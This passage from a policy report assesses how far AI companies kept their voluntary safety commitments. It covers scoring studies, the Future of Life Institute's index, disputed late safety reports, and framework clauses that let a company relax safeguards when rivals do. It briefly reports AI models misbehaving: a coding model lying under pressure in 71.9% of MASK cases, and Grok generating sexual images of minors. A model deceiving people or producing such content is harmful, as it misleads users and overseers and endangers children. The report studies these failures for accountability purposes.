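The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. They suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

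The effect of signing early is hard to separate from other differences between the companies. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and they have the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but scored 36.7%, level with the weaker companies in the second group. Although this comparison rests on one company, being a large frontier developer seems to predict a high score better than signing early does.

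Some of the odd results among the lower scores may also have arisen because the same eight promises went to both companies that train frontier models and companies that mostly build products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues think a few of the promises made little sense for the second group, and they recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

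The central Seoul promise is easier to check because the signatories agreed to publish something by a fixed date. The Midas Project issued its grades on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, according to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Risk thresholds were vague at every company, according to the release, including those that had published on time.

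The letter grades combine two failings, since a company could lose marks for publishing nothing or for publishing something weak. The tracker's creator advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. Counting missing documents requires less judgment than assigning grades.

By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

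These add up to twenty companies because four more joined after the summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains. Ten months after the deadline, ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, two had published something that only partly fits, and four had published nothing. Those four are about as clear a case of a broken promise as the scoring studies offer, because the promise was to publish, and outsiders can check that without knowing what happens inside the company.

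Little had changed by the middle of 2026. In June, METR still counted twelve frameworks, but it listed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company had replaced in February, so the count may have been some months old. In July, the Future of Life Institute confirmed that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

A published framework may still commit its company to very little, so a group of researchers scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one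 that writes "we will".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, which was also the median, and xAI and Nvidia each scored 16%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) scored lowest. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and none reached 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify.

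These scores don't measure how far the companies kept their Seoul promises. The researchers deliberately chose a standard well above current practice, and they concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company could fully satisfy the Seoul text and still score 30%. A framework could also score well and make no difference, because the researchers judged only whether it describes a process, not whether the process is any good or whether the company follows it.

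The researchers estimated what was feasible by combining the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its rivals' best provisions would get 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where it would get 75% against a median of 20%. Provisions such as independent audits and clear lines of responsibility have existed in other industries for decades, so companies could do better on governance now and mostly haven't. For analysing and evaluating risk, the hypothetical company would get only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. This somewhat supports the explanation that promises are weak because the science is immature, but only for that part of the frameworks.

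The ranking calls for some caution because the researchers' organization helped G42 write the framework that came third, as they disclose. Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five newer versions, starting with 3.0 in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute looks at much more than documents. For the fourth edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that humans might not be able to control), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies by area, though not every expert graded every area. They could weight the indicators within an area as they chose. A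 company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Company | Previous edition (winter 2025) | July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
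| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies fell and one rose, but the changes are weaker evidence of decline than they look. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the index still lists it as a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. xAI, which fell furthest in the ranking, failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, so some of its drop may reflect the missing response. Its failing grade for current harms is better supported, because reviewers cited reports that its model Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale.

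Only a small part of the index concerns promises. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments, and four cover safety frameworks. Most of the others cover things the companies never promised the White House or the Seoul summit, such as performance on safety benchmarks or the quality of whistleblowing policies. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Someone who opposes that ban would be unlikely to mark a company down for not endorsing it.

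The finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their pause commitments is more relevant than any of the grades. It is based on the companies' own texts, so it would hold even if every grade in the table were too harsh. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

The absolute grades deserve more scepticism than the ranking because they depend more on the reviewers' views. Axios described reviewers including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, all university researchers, as sharing the institute's fears. Russell gave dire warnings at a UN conference the week the index came out. A fourth reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the more worried reviewers marked more harshly.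 Strong views of this kind would probably lower every company's grade and affect the order less.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes open-source developers. It told Axios that publishing its models' weights lets businesses build in the safety controls they need and lets outsiders scrutinize the models independently. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as one that rewards safeguards that survive when a customer retrains the model. This is much harder to achieve once anybody can download the weights. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta had long published the weights of its models when it produced a framework in February 2025.

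### What the scores measure

| Study | What the scorers examined | Why a company could score badly without breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosure: evidence in the companies' own publications | It did what it promised and kept quiet |
| Midas Project tracker | Disclosure and quality of text: whether a framework exists and how good it is | It published a framework that the grader found vague |
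| METR | Disclosure: whether a framework exists | Hardly possible, apart from disputes over what counts as a framework |
| 65-criteria assessment | Quality of text: what the framework contains | The criteria ask for more than the company promised |
| Future of Life Institute | A mixture of disclosure, text and conduct | Most of the indicators concern things it never promised |

The difference in method can change how the companies rank. Google comes third on the White House commitments, far ahead of Meta, and is also well ahead of Meta in the institute's index. On the text of the frameworks alone, Meta is one point ahead, partly because Google DeepMind's framework has more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Neither ranking is wrong, because a company can do more than it has bound itself to do. The distinction matters to someone considering a law because a regulator can enforce only what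 is binding.

How a study treats missing disclosures matters just as much. Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence on weight security as a zero. The Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. As a result, weight security is the most striking failure in Wang and colleagues' study but barely shows up in the institute's index.

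None of the studies examines in depth what companies do internally. The index comes closest because it includes benchmark results, lawsuits and cases of alleged retaliation against staff, but the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. A company that publishes false information about its testing could score well in all five studies. Looking at single incidents, such as the disputed release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, can sometimes reveal a broken promise that doesn't show up in an average score.

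On the other hand, the scores may have some effect on companies. Tegmark told Axios that his institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that over half of them now answer it, after showing little interest at first. He has an obvious interest in believing this, since the survey is his institute's own. If he is right, though, outside scoring provides a little of the monitoring that the White House never set up, and makes a breach more damaging to a company's reputation.

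### The missing comparison group

To learn whether the promises changed anything, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or with their own conduct before signing. None of these studies made either comparison. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. The 65-criteria study covered only companies that had published a framework. The 53% average could therefore be a large improvement on what the companies would otherwise have done, or no improvement.

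The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with companies that didn't. It includes two that never signed (Alibaba and DeepSeek) and two that signed but never published a framework (Mistral and Z.ai). For safety frameworks, Alibaba and Z.ai both got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F, so signing without publishing a framework made no visible difference. But four companies are far too few to support a general conclusion, and the institute attributes the Chinese companies' marks largely to Chinese regulation.

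A comparison over time would have a different problem, because some of the best performers started early. METR dates the first framework to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul promise, so that promise can't be why the framework exists. If Wang and colleagues are right that the early White House signatories were already working in ways that fit the commitments, the companies with the highest scores may be the ones that had to change least.

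The studies also have no comparison group for testing the effect of law. Wang and colleagues write that little evidence exists on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory approaches, since most of the policies are so recent. The EU's AI Act, the strictest AI law, applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe as well as to European ones. Mistral's last place is therefore not evidence against regulation, even though the company is based in the EU. The institute remarks that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. This is more suggestive evidence for regulation, but the same companies were also releasing more dangerous models at the time, which would have been a reason to update their frameworks with or without a law.

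### Why the scores don't identify competition as the cause

None of the studies measured competitive pressure, so they couldn't test whether it lowered any company's score. At first glance, the results suggest the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies competing hardest, take the top two places in all three of the full rankings, and the signatories without a framework are mostly companies well behind the leaders.

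This doesn't refute the theory. The leading companies have more money, larger safety teams and far more journalists watching them than Inflection does, and these advantages could easily hide the effect of competition in a ranking. The theory is also about whether Anthropic keeps fewer promises than it would if its rivals were two years behind, and ranking Anthropic against Adobe can't show that.

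Scoring companies repeatedly would be more useful than scoring them once. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators the same between editions so that scores can be compared, but letter grades averaged over 37 indicators are too coarse to show what happened to one promise. The study with 65 criteria came closer. Google DeepMind and xAI both rewrote their frameworks during the assessment and lost marks on several criteria, but the researchers found no clear justification for the changes, so they couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or merely backed away. Comparing the date of each rewrite with the dates of rivals' releases would be a better test, but none of the scorers has tried it.

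The reviewers for the institute's index blame competition, arguing that letting a company relax its safeguards when rivals lack similar ones encourages a collective race to the bottom. That is a reasonable inference from what the frameworks permit, but such a clause shows only that a company wanted the option, not that a rival's behaviour ever led the company to use it.

Together, the results match one prediction of the competition theory. Every leading Western developer except Mistral has kept the easier promise, to publish a framework, but four of them have weakened the more burdensome promise to pause. Fading political pressure would produce much the same pattern, though, since companies that no longer feared a law would also drop their most burdensome promises first.

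## Case reports of broken, late and disputed promises

Case reports show when a company acted and what reasons it gave, which scores leave out. The best-documented cases concern Google, xAI and OpenAI, and run from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 to a Google release in February 2026. One is a clear breach, but in most of the others the company and its critics disagree about what a word in the promise meant.

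### Gemini 2.5 Pro

By March 2025 Google had promised several times to report on the safety of its new models. It told the White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", and in October 2023 it accepted a voluntary G7 code of conduct with a similar clause. In paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII, it promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

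Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the promises didn't cover the model because it was too weak. The dates in the table come from Nolan and Kahn's *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), TIME, Nolan's report on the British lawmakers, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

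| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that it had published no model card because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | Published a short model card that didn't mention outside testers |
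| 28 April | Added 17 pages of test results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report, still without naming the testers |
| Late August | Told TIME who some of the testers were |

The "experimental" label is hard to accept. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, described such rollouts as limited releases for collecting feedback before the real launch. But according to TIME, Google had already given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying that it wanted to get it into more hands "asap". In a 17-page document dated 28 April, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The public had to wait 34 days for this finding while the model was already in use.

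PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which sixty British lawmakers signed in August, asked Google DeepMind to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. Google answered that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The statement about safety checks was therefore accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the institute checked models before release.

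Safety researchers who discussed the letter online disagreed about which promise Google had breached, if any. One sceptic pointed out that neither the White House text nor the Seoul text requires a report on the day of release. Others replied that anyone who hears a company promise to report on its models will assume the reports will come in time to be useful, and that a company that wants two months should say so. The sceptic eventually agreed that, on balance, Google hadn't fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but doubted that those commitments mattered much. He also preferred a deadline of a month after release, because a release-day deadline encourages rushed tests. By that standard, the first model card was on time and the detailed results were three days late.

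Some of the letter's defenders were less concerned about the delay than about the reason for it. They suspected that Google hadn't finished testing, which would breach paragraph I. They also reasoned that if the British institute had no early access, probably no other outsider did. Google said it had completed tests before the release, and nobody has shown otherwise. It named three private firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among its outside testers, but the dates they received the model aren't public. The lack of British access is limited evidence of a breach, because paragraph I calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and refers to a company's home government, which for Google is in Washington, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

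PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, but it called the breach of paragraph VIII explicit. Its case on paragraph VIII is stronger. In April, reporters asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. Google explained the British institute's role about five months after the release. It could argue that paragraph VIII calls for a general description of how outsiders take part, not an account of each model, but refusing to answer the reporters' question is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

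The safety report and the explanation of who had tested the model were both late. Whether Google broke its promise about testing before release is still disputed.

### The Deep Think update

The second Google case concerns the company's own framework. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the framework commits Google to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

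Google published plenty of evidence that the system had improved. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports gold-medal performance on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. Google's framework covers chemical weapons, so a large improvement in chemistry ability is a reason to repeat the safety tests, even though solving Olympiad problems is far from making a weapon.

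When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Those evaluations are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). Asked a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

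A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google's publicity supports this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google as saying that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Gemini 3.1 Pro had debuted in Deep Think the week before. "Core intelligence" is a marketing phrase and may not mean the same weights, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that Deep Think was running on the old model.

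The dispute about the weights is also partly irrelevant, because the promise, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on whether performance rose materially, and it plainly did. A mode that lets a model reason for longer can raise its scores without any change to the weights, which may explain some of the gap between 31.1% and 84.6%. Google had also published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, so it had not always relied on the tests of the underlying model.

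If Google did run the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and only failed to show the results. This case is disputed, and outsiders can't settle it without seeing the evaluations and their dates.

### xAI's late framework

Like the other Seoul signatories, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It published a draft that month, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. In mid-May, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that it had missed this deadline. In July, the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) still called the framework a draft. The full version is dated 20 August 2025.

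Accounts of how late xAI's framework was differ because there were two deadlines. The August version missed the Seoul deadline by six months and xAI's own deadline, 10 May, by 102 days. Gallagher conflates the two, writing that xAI was six months past its "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments". The Seoul text doesn't define a minimum length or level of detail, so a reader could count the February draft as a framework, though that is generous to a document full of placeholders. On that reading, xAI met the Seoul deadline but still missed its own.

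xAI was also late with a safety report. It released its flagship model Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported a few days later. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it had accepted much the same reporting promise at Seoul. At the end of August, TIME wrote that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4. This was out of date, because a document that xAI published on 26 August repeatedly refers to a Grok 4 model card. The report was therefore late by several weeks rather than missing.

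### A limit on lying

xAI broke its own rule in the clearest breach in this group. In its August framework, xAI (2025) promised to deploy a system only if it maintained "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK tests whether a model will say something it has otherwise indicated is false. The testers ask the model a question neutrally more than once, then ask it again in a situation that pressures the model to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them. A rate of 50% doesn't mean the model lies to half its users, because ordinary users seldom apply such pressure.

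Six days after the date on the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the new coding model. xAI wrote that this posed no serious concern for the time being, because it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate, since the training had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. If so, the rate may reflect the model's tendency to follow instructions as much as its tendency to deceive.

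The rule has no exception for coding models, so the score xAI published shows that it broke its promise, even if the score might not matter for these reasons. xAI doesn't mention the limit anywhere in the card, where it explains that it ran the honesty test because the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Gallagher adds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous in coding than in conversation, because coding models act with less supervision.

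It is much less clear that the breach made anybody less safe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has little to do with catastrophic risks from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. A limit that allows a model to lie on 49% of the questions was also never strict. xAI also reported that the coding model was less capable than Grok 4 on every test it ran for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

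Later models scored close to the limit. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. For Grok 4 Fast, Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't, and xAI's rule doesn't specify which of the two counts. The limit may have influenced how xAI trained these models, or only which setting xAI regarded as the real test. xAI has since issued a new framework, dated 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026), so anyone judging a release has to check which version applied at the time.

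xAI was easy to catch because it had written down a number. Most companies' thresholds are too vague for an outsider to apply, and a company with no numerical limit on dishonesty could have released the same model with the same score without breaking any promise. Case reports therefore tend to penalize specific promises. A company that noticed this would have a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

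### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI had made the same reporting promises as Google. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a safety report for the model. According to Nolan, OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

Whether OpenAI owed a report under the White House promise depends on the ambiguous word "current". It probably did if "current" means the frontier of July 2023, but not if it means the frontier on the day of release. Even under the broader Seoul definition, a model that trails its own maker's best systems arguably isn't covered. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is disputed, and its reading is at least a natural one.

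OpenAI's critics have a firmer complaint about Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, by TIME's count, which is as long as Google took to publish the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both documents were late in the sense that they came out after the public had begun using the products. OpenAI said it had tested Deep Research rigorously before release.

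### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In the oldest case, OpenAI made a promise on its own initiative. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said that over the next four years this work would receive a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Compute means processing power, mostly specialized chips, and every other research team at the company wanted it too.

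OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, then about 25 people, in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter and teams could ask for more between reviews, but these sources said its leaders routinely turned down such requests from Superalignment. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

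OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment. Some weeks later, in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. OpenAI also told the senators that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team.

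The arithmetic was ambiguous from the start. Suppose OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips by July 2023 (the number is invented). One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which of several readings was right:

- 20% in each of the four years, or 20,000 chips every year;
- 5% a year, or 5,000 chips every year;
- 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, and the remaining 14,000 to 17,000 chips in the fourth.

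OpenAI had clearly fallen short by May 2024 on the first reading, but on the last, very little was due by then, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The fraction applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips.

OpenAI's explanation to the senators makes the promise easier to keep. Controlling superintelligent systems is a narrow research problem, while "safety" can include filters that block harmful requests and routine tests before each release, much of which OpenAI would have to do anyway. If the promise was to the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke it by disbanding the team without having provided the compute. Whether OpenAI kept a promise to safety research in general is disputed, and outsiders can't settle that without the company's own account of how it used the compute.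 The first interpretation is more natural because OpenAI announced the compute and the team together.

### Who picks the cases

These cases aren't a representative sample. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby in London, although it was also concerned about apparent violations elsewhere. Some safety researchers objected that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. Supporters of the letter replied that Google's good reputation was a reason to choose it, since few people knew it had fallen short. That makes sense for a campaign, but it makes the attention a case gets a poor guide to how serious the case is.

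Watchdogs also have no reason to announce that a company published a report on time. Calculating how often companies break their promises would require a list of every release the promises covered, including the uneventful ones. The Midas Project's tracker is designed to find violations, and Gallagher's article draws on it for a selection of cases, including a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

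Counting articles can also overstate the evidence. Wiggers and Çelebi both relied on the Midas Project for the news that xAI had missed its May deadline, and Gallagher's account comes from the Midas Project itself, so the three reports amount to roughly one source. The date on xAI's final framework does confirm the delay. The 20% case is harder to check. Its sources are anonymous, as some feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can compare their account with its budgets.

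Small errors are common too. TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024 instead of May, and Wiggers places xAI's February 2025 draft at the Seoul summit, which took place nine months earlier. TIME counts eight pages in Google's first model card, while Nolan counts six. None of these errors changes a verdict, but they are a reason to check the companies' own documents before using these cases as evidence in a legislature.

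### Haste, rivalry or disorganisation

None of the companies in these cases defended itself by pointing to a rival. Google said its release was experimental and that Deep Think ran on an older model. xAI said its model was for coding. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier and that the 20% was for the whole company. These are all arguments about what the promise covered. Clearer definitions would have prevented several of the disputes, and a law could supply them, but so could a better-drafted promise. The lawmakers' first request to Google was for a definition of "deployment".

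Critics outside the companies were more willing to blame competition. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies which miss such basic commitments are "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought the pressure to be first had grown. Both are informed observers, but they inferred the motive from the delay. Google's wish to get the model to users "asap" is better evidence because it comes from the company, but it doesn't show whether the haste was a response to a rival.

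The pattern does fit competition in one respect. Publishing a safety report is little burden to a company unless it has to come out on the day of release, when the company may have to hold back a finished product while somebody completes the tests or writes them up. Companies in a race are mainly short of time, which is consistent with Google and OpenAI eventually publishing the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research. GPT-4.1 fits less well, since OpenAI didn't plan to publish a report on it.

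Disorganisation would explain the late reports almost as well. Within two days in April 2025, Google told one outlet that a report was on its way and another that it had published none because the release was experimental. These statements are compatible, but they suggest Google had no settled procedure. Internal politics may have played a part at OpenAI. Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's trouble getting chips grew worse after November 2023, when its co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would fit a company that had always put products first.

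Political pressure was fading at the same time. Most of the late reports date from 2025, after the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. In Britain, Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the government had delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the American approach. A company deciding that spring whether to hold a model back for its safety report faced more competition and had less reason to fear a law. Its internal schedule, showing when the testers finished and who decided not to wait, would help to distinguish the effect of competition from that of weaker political pressure.

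## Framework clauses that let a company relax safeguards if a rival does

Several companies' safety frameworks take rivals' behaviour into account. A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised this kind of clause. The fullest study of the wording is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. It found explicit or implicit references to rivals' models in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

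The clauses depend on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model, or whatever competitors offer today. The first two are fixed, but the last changes whenever a competitor releases something, and that competitor may be using the company's own models as its baseline.

Other industries normally compare risk with a baseline, but not with a careless competitor. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

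### How the wording changed

A footnote in Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made a very narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception applied only where AI could help stop the bad actor, and Anthropic would consult government authorities first.

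In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. It said Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic would then add only a little to the danger, whereas in 2023 its reason for loosening restrictions had been to help stop a catastrophe. Anthropic also dropped its promise to consult the government first, and said it would instead publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

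OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The company added one in April 2025, announcing in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark. The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is stricter than the one-line version. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI has to:

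- confirm rigorously that a rival has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards;
- judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- stay more protective than the rival, and share information that backs this up.

A less noticed passage in the same framework has none of these conditions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' dangerous models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI could therefore accept slightly weaker safeguards in a routine decision because a rival was careless, without ever using the formal clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders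 might still find out.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, didn't refer to marginal risk relative to competitors either. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This was the loosest of the clauses because it set no specific trigger. Google removed the sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version for security, under which it might accept weaker protection for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

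Meta built a comparison with other models into its threshold for the strictest safeguards. Under its February 2025 framework, a model was "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, one that "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon wouldn't be critical if a rival's model could help them just as well. The strictest safeguards would then never have applied, so Meta wouldn't have to relax them. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta used the test in practice.

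Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer in their February 2025 frameworks. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Its only example of such a tool was internet search, so it may not have had rival models in mind. These passages would allow a comparison with rivals, but neither company wrote that it would lower its safeguards because of such a comparison.

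### The texts in force in late 2026

OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it promised to develop the framework further. The other three companies with substantial clauses have since rewritten them. The newest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April; and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, released in April with the company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

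| Company | Date of text | How rivals' safeguards count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The 2024 clause is gone. If overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it has to explain the comparison in a risk report |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards on the four conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | It may count rivals' weaker safeguards in favour of a release when it assesses misuse, and may settle for security that matches theirs |
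| Meta | April 2026 | The main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. "Uniquely enable" survives in only one part of the critical threshold |

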